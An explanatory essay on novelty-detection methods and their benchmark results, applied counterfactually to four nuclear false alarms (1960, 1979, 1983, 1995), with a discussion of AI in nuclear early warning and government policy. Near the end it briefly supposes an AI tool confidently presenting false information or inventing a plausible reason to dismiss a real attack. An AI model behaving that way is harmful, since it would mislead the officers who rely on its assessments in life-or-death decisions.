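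With this threshold, about 1 per cent of new inputs of a familiar kind should raise a flag. How close the true rate is to 1 per cent depends on the amount of held-out data. With 1,000 independent examples, it will usually be between 0.4 and 1.6 per cent, and with 100,000 it will usually be between 0.94 and 1.06 per cent. Rouzoumka and colleagues give the general rule that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many.

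Very low false-flag rates are hard to guarantee. A system that checks its data every ten seconds makes 8,640 checks a day, so a 1 per cent rate would produce about 86 false flags a day. Cutting that to one a year would need a rate of about one in three million. Engineers would need many millions of held-out readings to confirm such a rate, unless they relied on a formula for the rare extremes, where a bell curve is most likely to be wrong.

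Some checks combine several scores. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) describes a method that converts each score into the share of familiar examples that look at least as strange. These shares are on a common scale, so the method can combine them and still keep the overall false-flag rate at the chosen level.

The promised rate of flags on good inputs is estimated from familiar data, so it holds only while normal data stay the same. A repaired sensor or an unusual winter could raise the rate without any fault or attack. The promise also does not cover misses, because familiar data contain no information about how many strange inputs will get through.

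### Inputs far from the familiar data and close to it

Researchers estimate misses by testing detectors on inputs known to be unfamiliar. The most common large test uses ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, as the familiar data. A standard measure, FPR@95, is the percentage of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95 per cent of familiar images pass. FPR stands for "false positive rate", but "miss rate" is clearer because a false positive here is an unfamiliar image that the check accepts.

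*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong image classifier. The table gives the best detector's miss rate on six of the paper's test sets. Unfamiliar images are usually labelled "far" if they are very different from the familiar ones and "near" if they are similar.

| Test set | What it contains | Usual label | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
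| iNaturalist | Plants | Far | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs | Far | 5.8% |
| NINCO | Hand-checked images from other categories | Near | 16.9% |
| Textures | Surfaces and patterns | Far | 21.2% |
| SSB hard | Categories similar to ImageNet's own | Near | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Objects that ImageNet itself mislabels | Near | 65.0% |

The 655 images in Fi-ImageNet-1k come from ImageNet itself. One shows a fish called a Denison barb, labelled "electric ray". People had accepted them all as members of a category, so it isn't surprising that the detectors did too.

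Rozumnyi and colleagues report whichever detector did best on each test set, which makes these figures too favourable, because an operator facing something unknown could not choose that way. Several of the older test sets also contain some images that do belong to ImageNet categories, which makes the figures too harsh. In a cleaned sample from eleven such sets, the best miss rate was 12.2 per cent.

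The near and far labels for ImageNet are partly circular. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that they depend on how hard the images are to detect, so the near ones are bound to look harder. The gap between near and far is still real, because it also appears in smaller tests that group images by content, which avoid some of this circularity. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), a detector whose familiar data were CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, missed only 0.01 per cent of handwritten digits but 60.1 per cent of the photographs in the similar CIFAR-10 set.

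No single detector is best for every network and every kind of unfamiliar data. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network that differed only in their training. The kind of unfamiliar data accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in results, and the pairing of detector and training method accounted for another 21 per cent. Some of the highest-ranked detectors did well with one version and poorly with another. Versions that classified more accurately were not reliably better for detecting unfamiliar data.

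Detectors can also miss things a person would notice. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that some detectors can struggle even with extremely different inputs. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier of skin lesions on photographs with ink marks. They used AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores as stranger than a random familiar one, which is 50 per cent for a detector that guesses. The AUROC for Mahalanobis distance, one of the detection methods, was 31.5 per cent higher for red ink, which resembled the lesions, than for black ink. The network had apparently learned features for reddish things, so the detector could miss a black mark even though it looked less like a lesion.

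### Tests on radar and infrared data

Radar images of the ground are closer to missile-warning data than photographs of plants are. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, applied the nearest-neighbour check to such images in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained networks on simulated images of ten types of target, with heavy artificial noise, and set the threshold for a false-flag rate of 1 per cent.

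The check flagged 1.0 to 1.7 per cent of new noisy simulated images, which is fairly close to the intended rate. It flagged every ordinary photograph and every image of pure noise. It also flagged 9 to 33 per cent of real radar images taken from similar angles, and 65 to 96 per cent of those taken from a much higher angle. The ranges cover four networks and three values of k.

The check also flagged 45 to 94 per cent of the simulated images without added noise, because they were cleaner than the training data. The networks still classified 91 to 99 per cent of these images correctly. Rainey and colleagues conclude that such a check can't replace a measure of accuracy.

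The flag still had some value. On the real images from similar angles, with k set to 1, the networks were wrong on 8 to 24 per cent of the unflagged images and 22 to 48 per cent of the flagged ones. Errors were roughly twice as likely on flagged images, though most answers on those images were correct.

The real images came from MSTAR, a US military collection from the 1990s. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews evidence that classifiers can score well on MSTAR by recognising the ground around a vehicle, because the same background appears in training and test images. A novelty check that uses the features these classifiers learn might respond to a change in the ground but miss a change of vehicle.

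Rouzoumka and colleagues used novelty in the opposite way, to find targets. They trained a network called an autoencoder to compress and rebuild radar echoes from sea with no targets in it, and used the rebuilding error as the novelty score. An echo that the network rebuilds badly might be a boat. Before they adjusted the data for local conditions, the network alone did worse than the best classical detector on two real recordings from the South African coast. After the adjustment, the two combined could detect signals roughly 1 to 2 decibels weaker (20 to 37 per cent less power) on one recording, with about half that improvement on the other.

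The mathematics is the same as before, but here a flag means "there may be a target" instead of "do not trust this answer". Someone has to choose between these meanings before connecting the check to a warning system, because the score alone doesn't show which one applies.

Infrared is harder because the targets that early-warning and missile-tracking systems look for have few features to compare. According to *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), they barely stand out from the background and have little shape or texture. *Anomaly-Aware YOLO* (2025) treats such targets as anomalies, much as Rouzoumka and colleagues do with boats. There seems to be no public test of whether a novelty check can recognise an unfamiliar condition of an infrared sensor, such as glare, so any figure for a satellite like Oko would be a guess.

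### Do the scores answer the right question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores will not fix these failures. Distance scores measure whether the features are unusual. The highest class probability and the energy score measure whether the classifier is unsure which of its categories to choose. Neither kind of score measures whether the input came from a different distribution than the training data.

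A network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks was tested on dogs. Its features for dogs almost completely overlapped with those for cats, because its training had not required it to tell them apart. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 53.7 per cent, barely better than guessing. Uncertainty is also an unreliable sign of novelty, since a classifier can be unsure about a familiar photograph that shows two objects and may be confident about an object that was not in its training data. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, scores of this kind missed more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images on average.

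Detecting unfamiliar images is a separate task from detecting a classifier's wrong answers. Krumpl and colleagues measured how well three scores could separate right from wrong answers on familiar images. The highest class probability had an AUROC of 85 per cent, nearest-neighbour distance 63 per cent, and GRAM, a method that compares patterns across many layers, 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. Yet GRAM was one of the most consistent detectors of unfamiliar images. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies with the same general result.

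Li and colleagues found that training a classifier with an extra category for "anything else" works only if the training examples resemble what turns up later. A network that had learned cups and skyscrapers as "anything else" recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters, which were closer to its familiar category of porcupines. Performance improved slowly as networks grew. Even a network trained on internet-scale data had features that could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images, so an error of over 5 per cent remained whatever score was used.

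Another reply is that some of the failures come from bad tests. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a document detector with an AUROC of 32.6 per cent, much worse than guessing. The test treated memos as unfamiliar although the detector's familiar data included memos. After he removed them and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1 per cent. But Balachandran does not claim to refute Li and colleagues. In his corrected tests, a program that had seen labelled examples of the unfamiliar documents still separated them better than any detector that had not.

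Rozumnyi and colleagues found much the same with networks that match images to words. The best of these networks missed 71.8 per cent of Fi-ImageNet-1k when given only the names of the familiar categories. It missed 51.3 per cent when given a list of similar things generated by a language model, and 6.0 per cent when given the correct names. The features contained most of the necessary information, but the check needed a list of what to look for. That supports the objection, but it also shows that a good list of possible surprises is useful.

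*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes a more practical approach: test the whole system on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and count both the unfamiliar inputs it misses and the mistakes it lets through on familiar ones. This doesn't make any score more accurate, but it would expose a check that catches unfamiliar inputs while missing ordinary mistakes.

Part of the objection does not apply to the satellite and radar counts in the earlier example, because engineers chose them for their importance, so the check does not depend on features that a classifier happened to learn. The rest still applies, because a low probability under familiar data does not show where a reading came from. Bayes' rule also requires the prior odds of another source and the chance that it would produce the same reading, and the familiar data supply neither. For a reading of (10, 10), the other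 source could be a fault or an attack, and engineers would have to estimate how often each produces such a reading. They might have a few recorded faults to use, but only simulations of an attack.

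## Would a novelty check have caught each alarm?

As far as anyone knows, none of the four warning systems had a novelty check, so any judgement of how one would have performed is counterfactual. If engineers had added a present-day check to the equipment of the time and changed nothing else, the result would have depended mainly on which recordings they fitted it on and where they attached it. It could have scored the raw signal, the track a computer builds from successive detections, the messages between command posts or the final display. A single-stream check receives data from only one of these places, while a cross-sensor check compares independent sources.

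### The moon, 1960

Engineers at Thule would have had very little data to fit a novelty check on, because the station had been in service for less than a week. The earliest recordings probably contained no moon echoes, because the moon was too far south to rise at Thule's latitude in the last week of September. They also contained no missiles, apart from any simulated ones.

A check on the track would probably have flagged the moon if its features included how long an object stays in a fan. At a distance of 3,000 kilometres, a fan one degree thick is about 52 kilometres deep, and a missile gaining 3 kilometres of height a second crosses it in about 17 seconds. The moon took about 25 minutes to cross. If one standard deviation in the familiar crossing times is a factor of two, and the threshold passes 99 per cent of them, the check would flag anything that stayed in the fan for more than about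 105 seconds. It would therefore have flagged the moon long before the upper fan detected it.

The check could have seen one long track only if the computer had joined the successive echoes into a single object. If the computer treated each echo as a new object, as the stories of hundreds of missiles suggest, the check would have received hundreds of short tracks instead.

A check that used only distance and direction would probably have classed the moon's echo as familiar. Range folding made the echo appear somewhere within 5,550 kilometres, and the radar searched for missiles out to 4,630 kilometres, so a missile could appear at about five in six of the possible folded distances.

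The raw echo was also unusually long. A missile is so small that its echo lasts about as long as the pulse, two thousandths of a second. The edge of the moon's visible face is about 1,740 kilometres farther away than the centre, so the moon's echo trails off for almost 12 thousandths of a second more. This tail is faint because most of the power comes back from near the centre. If the receiver could distinguish the tail from noise, a check on the raw signal could have flagged the moon at once.

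But a check fitted on a few days of recordings would also have flagged many other signals. Interference from vehicles and echoes from satellites, which caused later false reports at the station, might have been as unfamiliar as the moon, and the first real missile would have been too.

### The test data, 1979

By 1979 NORAD had years of data but none from a real attack, so its examples of what an attack looks like on a display came mainly from exercises. A novelty check on the display stream would have passed the simulated attack as familiar if engineers had included exercises in the check's reference data. Without them, it would have flagged a display of more than 200 missiles, because an ordinary day's data contain nothing like it.

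Neither choice would have helped much. The check would have scored the simulated attack nearly the same as a real attack of the same size, because the people who wrote the scenario meant it to look real.

Stored exercises might have been more useful for flagging incoming data that matched one of them too closely, since a real attack would almost certainly not repeat a scenario missile for missile. This check would miss any scenario on its first run, so it would have caught the November data only if NORAD had already run and saved the same scenario. It might also have caught the Soviet false alarm of March 1979, when a computer treated calibration data for an American missile as real.

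A cross-sensor check would have caught the error within seconds by comparing the missiles on the display with what the satellites and radars were detecting. It would have needed to receive the sensor data directly, as the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon did, because a check inside NORAD's own computers might have received simulated sensor reports that matched the simulated missiles.

Officers made the same comparison in about a minute, so the machine would have saved little time. It might have kept the ten fighters on the ground, but only if NORAD's rules had required commanders to wait for its result.

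This kind of check can work only where the sensors' coverage overlaps. In the Soviet alarm of January 1978, a radar site's training program produced a simulated attack from China. Oko covered the American missile fields, so it could not have confirmed or ruled out a launch from China.

### The sunlight, 1983

Engineers would have fitted Oko's novelty check to recordings of rocket flames and the ordinary background. A check on brightness alone would probably have passed the sunlight, because the system's software had already accepted it as a flame. Petrov spoke of 28 or 29 levels of checks. Any false signal that passes all of them looks like a launch in everything they measure, so a novelty check using the same measurements would find little unusual about it.

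The sun's position would have been a useful extra feature when combined with brightness. An Oko satellite returned to the same point above the Earth about four minutes earlier each day, so the sun's direction at that point changed by only about one degree from one day to the next. The lighting on 26 September was therefore almost the same as on the 25th, and a check on sun angle alone would have found nothing strange. A check that scored brightness and sun angle together could have flagged what was new, a bright point over the missile fields while the satellite was facing the sun.

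But the check would probably have flagged a real launch from Malmstrom that afternoon too, because the recordings are unlikely to have included many launches in similar light. The flag would have meant that this satellite's reports deserved less trust at that hour, which would still have been useful because the computer was rating their reliability as "highest".

A view from a second satellite could have helped more. Two satellites watching a real flame from different directions should both detect it, and their lines of sight should meet at one point. Sunlight reflected off a cloud is unlikely to be bright enough in both directions. American practice now relies on this principle. For instance, the 2011 instruction that Hayes analyses requires complete "stereo coverage" of an area before the satellites watching for regional missiles can have the top readiness rating there.

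This conclusion is less certain than the one for 1979, because Chatham House reports that the other Oko satellites gave the same readings as the first. If those readings were independent, an automatic comparison would have confirmed the false alarm. Radar would have shown that the alarm was false only after about a quarter of an hour.

### The research rocket, 1995

A novelty check fitted on the Russian database of missile tracks would probably have treated the Norwegian rocket as familiar in the first minute or two, since a computer reportedly matched it to a Trident missile. Inputs this close to the familiar data are the hardest to flag.

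A check fitted to earlier launches from Andøya would have given the opposite result, because this rocket flew much higher than the small ones before it. The result depends on which recordings engineers treat as familiar, and in this case they had two reasonable choices.

The shape of the rocket's path would also have looked odd. A missile taking the most efficient path to a target 1,800 kilometres away climbs to roughly 420 kilometres, but this rocket was heading for about 1,450. Once the motors had stopped, perhaps two or three minutes into the flight, a computer could have calculated that height from the rocket's speed and direction.

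None of these flags would have shown whether the rocket was hostile. A steep path is normal for research rockets, but it would also suit a warhead meant to explode in space. A cross-sensor check would have confirmed that the object was real, because several radars apparently tracked it, and that confirmation would have made the alarm look more serious.

A list of expected launches would have been more useful than a novelty check. Hayes notes that the American instruction has a separate category for research rockets, covering domestic and cooperative launches that the sensors might detect but are not expected to. A similar Russian list would have contained the Norwegian launch only if the foreign ministry's note had reached whoever kept the list. The note also covered 27 possible mornings, so a computer that relied on it might have dismissed a real missile launched from the same waters on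 any of them.

### What a flag leaves undone

A novelty flag means that the data are unlike the recordings, which is some way from meaning that the warning is false. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by:

P(flag if attack) / P(flag if false alarm)

Nobody has a recording of a nuclear attack, so a novelty check fitted only on real data would flag most attacks as unfamiliar. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it flagged 95 per cent of attacks and 60 per cent of false alarms. A flag would then raise the odds of an attack by a factor of about 1.6, and the absence of a flag would lower them by a factor of eight. An officer who dismissed a warning because it was flagged would be treating evidence for an attack as evidence against one.

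A flag from a cross-sensor check can point the other way, because silent satellites and radars count strongly against a mass attack.

Somebody also has to decide what the computer should do with a warning it flags. Deleting the warning may remove a real one, while passing it on with a note gives the crew one more thing to consider when they have only a few minutes. Checking another sensor is better, if there is one and there is enough time.

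According to Hayes's analysis, American operators must take two separate actions to release a report on regional missiles in peacetime, which reduces accidental releases. In a crisis or war, the site commander may drop the second action. Commanders could just as easily drop a rule requiring a second look at flagged warnings, when a mistake would be most dangerous.

Operators may also have a reason to release a flagged report anyway. Under the instruction, failing to report a real missile counts as "mission failure", whereas operators can correct a false report by cancelling it and telling everyone on the line. That makes sense for regional missiles, where troops may have only a few minutes to take cover and commanders accept more false reports to get faster warnings. The same instruction allows little error in warnings of an attack on North America.

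A novelty flag could have prompted people to look for other evidence earlier, but it would not have done the search for them. In 1979 they checked the direct sensor data, in 1983 they checked the optical picture, and in 1995 they kept tracking the rocket. They had to know what other evidence existed and which of it would settle the matter.

A novelty check would also do little to find the cause, although a list of the most unusual features might help an engineer decide where to start.

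American command posts may already have people whose job resembles a novelty check. Hayes thinks the "walkers" mentioned in the instruction are officers who move between consoles, looking for anomalies and working out discrepancies. He sees them as forerunners of AI support systems. His account is partly a guess, but if he is right, a walker who notices something odd can also ask the person at the next console about it.

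### Did Petrov have a judgement that machines lack?

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, is probably the best-known advocate of the view that he did. In a passage from his book *Army of None*, quoted on the website AI and Faith, Scharre writes that a machine in Petrov's place "would have done whatever it was programmed to do", without understanding the consequences.

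He expanded on this in an October 2025 interview for the podcast 80,000 Hours. He argued that an automated system would not have taken into account whether such a new satellite system deserved trust, that an attack with five missiles makes no strategic sense, or how many people a wrong decision would kill.

Programmers could arguably have written Petrov's best-known reason into the software with one more line that marked any small attack from a single base as doubtful. According to Podvig, the Soviet system already sorted alarms by size, with labels such as "a single target", "a group of targets" and "a massive launch". Chatham House accepts that software could take account of the number of missiles, but objects that programmers cannot foresee every case.

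The objection is a good one. The rule is easy to write now that we know which fact mattered. It would also have made a larger patch of sunlight look more like a real attack, and an enemy who learned of the rule could have kept an attack just under its limit. Petrov had several reasons for doubt and could decide that night how much weight to give each.

Petrov's doubts about the equipment would have been easier to automate than Scharre suggests. Engineers had records of how often the satellites failed, and a program could have used them to lower its confidence in a warning. The designers do not seem to have wanted that. Chatham House quotes Petrov as saying in 2015 that "we built the system to rule out the possibility of false alarms". Designers in 1983 would probably have built their own overconfidence into a machine, which supports Scharre's view.

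Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that an AI trained on the doctrine of 1983 might have recommended retaliation, because that doctrine probably called for an immediate response to any incoming attack. According to Podvig's research, however, Soviet planners had rejected launching on warning. One of his interviews suggests that the leaders might not have retaliated even after a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have thought it was an accident. An AI trained on the actual Soviet procedures might well have learned to wait.

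The general worry remains because doctrines change. Russia's 2020 doctrine explicitly allows a nuclear response to "reliable data" on a missile launch, and the 2024 version extends this to the mass take-off of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks this may be partly meant to keep an attacker uncertain. An AI trained on the text would need some way to account for that.

Brookings also concedes that a different officer might have taken the five missiles for a strike on the Soviet leadership, and that a very good AI might have shown restraint. So it matters which human a machine is compared with. CNAS's *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017) warns that the night could have ended in nuclear war if the officer on duty had simply trusted the system, so its warning is about people as much as machines.

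Petrov thought most of his colleagues would have started a war, according to Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, an extract from the book *The New Fire*. He was the only officer at the station with a civilian education, and he said the others "were taught to give and obey orders". He may have judged them too harshly, because officers at nearly all the Soviet missile command posts that received a mistaken alert order in the mid-1970s recognised the mistake, and they were professional soldiers too. But if he was even partly right, a machine would not have had to match Petrov to do better than the typical officer at the station.

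People cause false alarms as well as catch them. The Soviet alarm of January 1978 is a clearer example than the usual one, the simulated attack of November 1979. A machine that blocked the commander's unannounced demonstration would have prevented the 1978 alarm, but investigators never established whether a person or a computer let the simulated data out in 1979. Their role in causing alarms is a good argument for automating the barriers between test data and live data, but it has much less bearing on who should judge a warning once it has arrived.

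### From flags to arguments

Scharre's example of a programmed machine fits 1983 software better than today's AI. The podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that language models can be trained to be cautious and that they have a good deal of information about what is at stake and how a nuclear attack would probably unfold. Such a model might reason about five missiles much as Petrov did.

Scharre replied that it might, but asked how reliably. AI systems often do badly outside their training data, and nobody has data on a surprise nuclear attack. Engineers can test a self-driving car on real roads and count the accidents, but they have no comparable way to test a program that estimates the chance of an attack. If the program estimated 70 per cent, its explanation might not reflect how it had reached that number. More capable models reason better about unfamiliar situations, but there is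 still no record of real attacks to test them against.

Reports about the wider world can also mislead a machine if they are inaccurate. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack from signs such as stocks in blood banks. According to Scharre, the KGB judged its officers by how much they reported, so the officers sent in bogus data. A novelty check fitted to those reports would have treated exaggeration as normal.

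Scharre prefers a narrower use, in which officers ask an AI to make the best case that a warning is false. It might suggest a training tape, a research rocket or a broken sensor for the crew to check. This goes beyond a novelty check because it proposes causes that people can test. It would have suited the 1979 alarm well, because looking at the direct sensor data was enough to show that the warning was false. In 1995 it could have prompted somebody to ask whether Norway had announced a launch, but they might not have found the lost letter within ten minutes.

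Such a program would also produce arguments that a real attack was a false alarm, because that is what it would be designed to do. The crew should therefore give its argument no weight until they have tested it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns, among its concerns about using AI in early warning, that generative AI can present false information with confidence. Inventing a plausible reason to ignore a real attack would be an especially bad mistake.

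The program would also work best on causes that somebody has already thought of. In 1960 nobody had listed the moon as a possible cause, but a program might have identified it if its data had included the fact that the Navy was bouncing radio messages off the moon.

### What governments say about AI in warning today

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) points out that nuclear operations have used some form of automation for decades. It is much harder to find out where they use modern AI, because governments disclose little about it.

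US Strategic Command, which now controls the American nuclear forces, has made the clearest official statements. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that the command's 2025 statement to Congress was its first to devote a section to AI in nuclear command. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, called AI "central" to modernising these systems and said that human judgement would remain the final authority on using nuclear weapons. His successor, Admiral Correll, has said that AI will not replace people for key decisions, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He expects AI to notice signs of change long before an analyst could, but thinks the country is "not where we need to be yet" in using new technology.

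Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine data from many sensors so that warning systems produce fewer false positives and confirm real threats sooner. They think this work is very probably under way, partly because AI companies have begun working with the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Those partnerships are weak evidence about warning systems, since they concern research.

A Pentagon request to industry is better evidence of intentions. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a planned system that would combine radar, satellite images, video and intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores. It should show results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The alerts would support decisions made by an analyst, under a person's supervision, or with no person involved. The request covers missile defence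 and threats in space, so it does not show that anyone plans to automate judging whether a nuclear attack is under way.

Contractors have to show that their tools are faster and more accurate than existing ones. None of the requirements Peck lists covers how a tool behaves on data unlike anything it was trained on. A confidence score is little help with such data, since Oko rated its false launch reports as highly reliable.

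Combining data can also hide the disagreement that a cross-sensor check is meant to detect. Suppose a program starts from even odds of an attack. The satellite data favour an attack by 10,000 to 1, and the radar data count against it by 100 to 1. Multiplying these gives odds of 100 to 1 in favour, which a display would show as 99 per cent. An officer who saw only that number would not know that the radar data counted against an attack and that dual phenomenology therefore required him to wait.

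In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom think China may be heading towards this problem. China has built infrared satellites and large radars, so it could require both to agree before launching. But in several studies, Chinese military researchers aim for one combined verdict, and a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found more concern about missed detections than American military analysts showed. Other Chinese researchers, however, have studied the causes of false alarms in infrared satellites. Richter and Tom acknowledge that outsiders can't be sure what China requires before a launch.

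They suggest that a separate program for each type of sensor would be a sign that China was keeping the checks independent. According to Rodriguez's summary of the interview, Scharre makes a similar proposal and adds that the programs should learn from separate data. This matters because two programs trained on the same exercises could both accept the same simulated attack.

New sensors create a further difficulty. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the United States has retired its last two satellites of that type and is preparing to field a new warning network. Operators had decades to learn how glare, fires and harmless launches appear on the old sensors. Some recordings from those sensors will carry over, but a check fitted on them may flag ordinary data from a new sensor, much as the check on radar images flagged pictures that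 were cleaner than its training data.

Most government promises concern the decision to launch, not the warning that leads to it. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Scharre notes that Britain and France have made similar statements. Chris McGuire, quoted in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, thinks extending such limits to every part of nuclear command would be "profoundly wrong", because AI will greatly improve early warning. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that many specialists who fear AI's effects on nuclear stability also see possible benefits in warning.

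On 1 December 2025 the United Nations adopted the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), which also covers command, control and communications. The earlier committee vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against the text, which demands human control and oversight. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained, so the remaining ones abstained. A year later, 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons repeated the call for human control at a UN conference. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026).

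Three of the states that voted against the resolution have nevertheless promised to keep a person in charge of the decision to launch missiles. But that promise still allows software to produce the warning that person relies on. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes a similar concern, that people may have too little time to assess the military targets AI recommends. Such promises would also be hard for other countries to verify because, as Scharre points out, countries can count a rival's missile silos but won't let a rival inspect their nuclear software.

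### The four alarms compared

The verdicts on the two kinds of check in this table are counterfactual, and the one for 1979 is the most secure.

| Alarm | What persuaded people | Single-stream check | Cross-sensor check | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960, moon echoes | The computer predicted no impact points | Probably a flag if it measured duration or the shape of the echo, and probably none if it used only folded range | Not possible, as there was no second station or satellite | Whether the computer joined the echoes into one track, and how much a few days of recordings could teach a check |
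| 1979, test data | Satellites and radars detected no attack | No flag if exercises counted as familiar, otherwise a flag that a real attack would also raise | Would have exposed the error in seconds, using sensor data that bypassed NORAD's computers | Whether commanders would have waited for the result before launching fighters |
| 1983, sunlight | By Petrov's account, too few missiles, an unreliable system and no confirmation | Probably no flag on brightness alone, but perhaps one on brightness combined with sun angle | A second satellite at another angle would probably have exposed it, while radar would have taken about 15 minutes | Why the other satellites reportedly matched |
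| 1995, research rocket | The rocket's path led away from Russia | Probably no flag at first if fitted on missile tracks, then perhaps one for the steep path | Would have confirmed a real rocket | What the rocket was carrying, which neither check could have shown |
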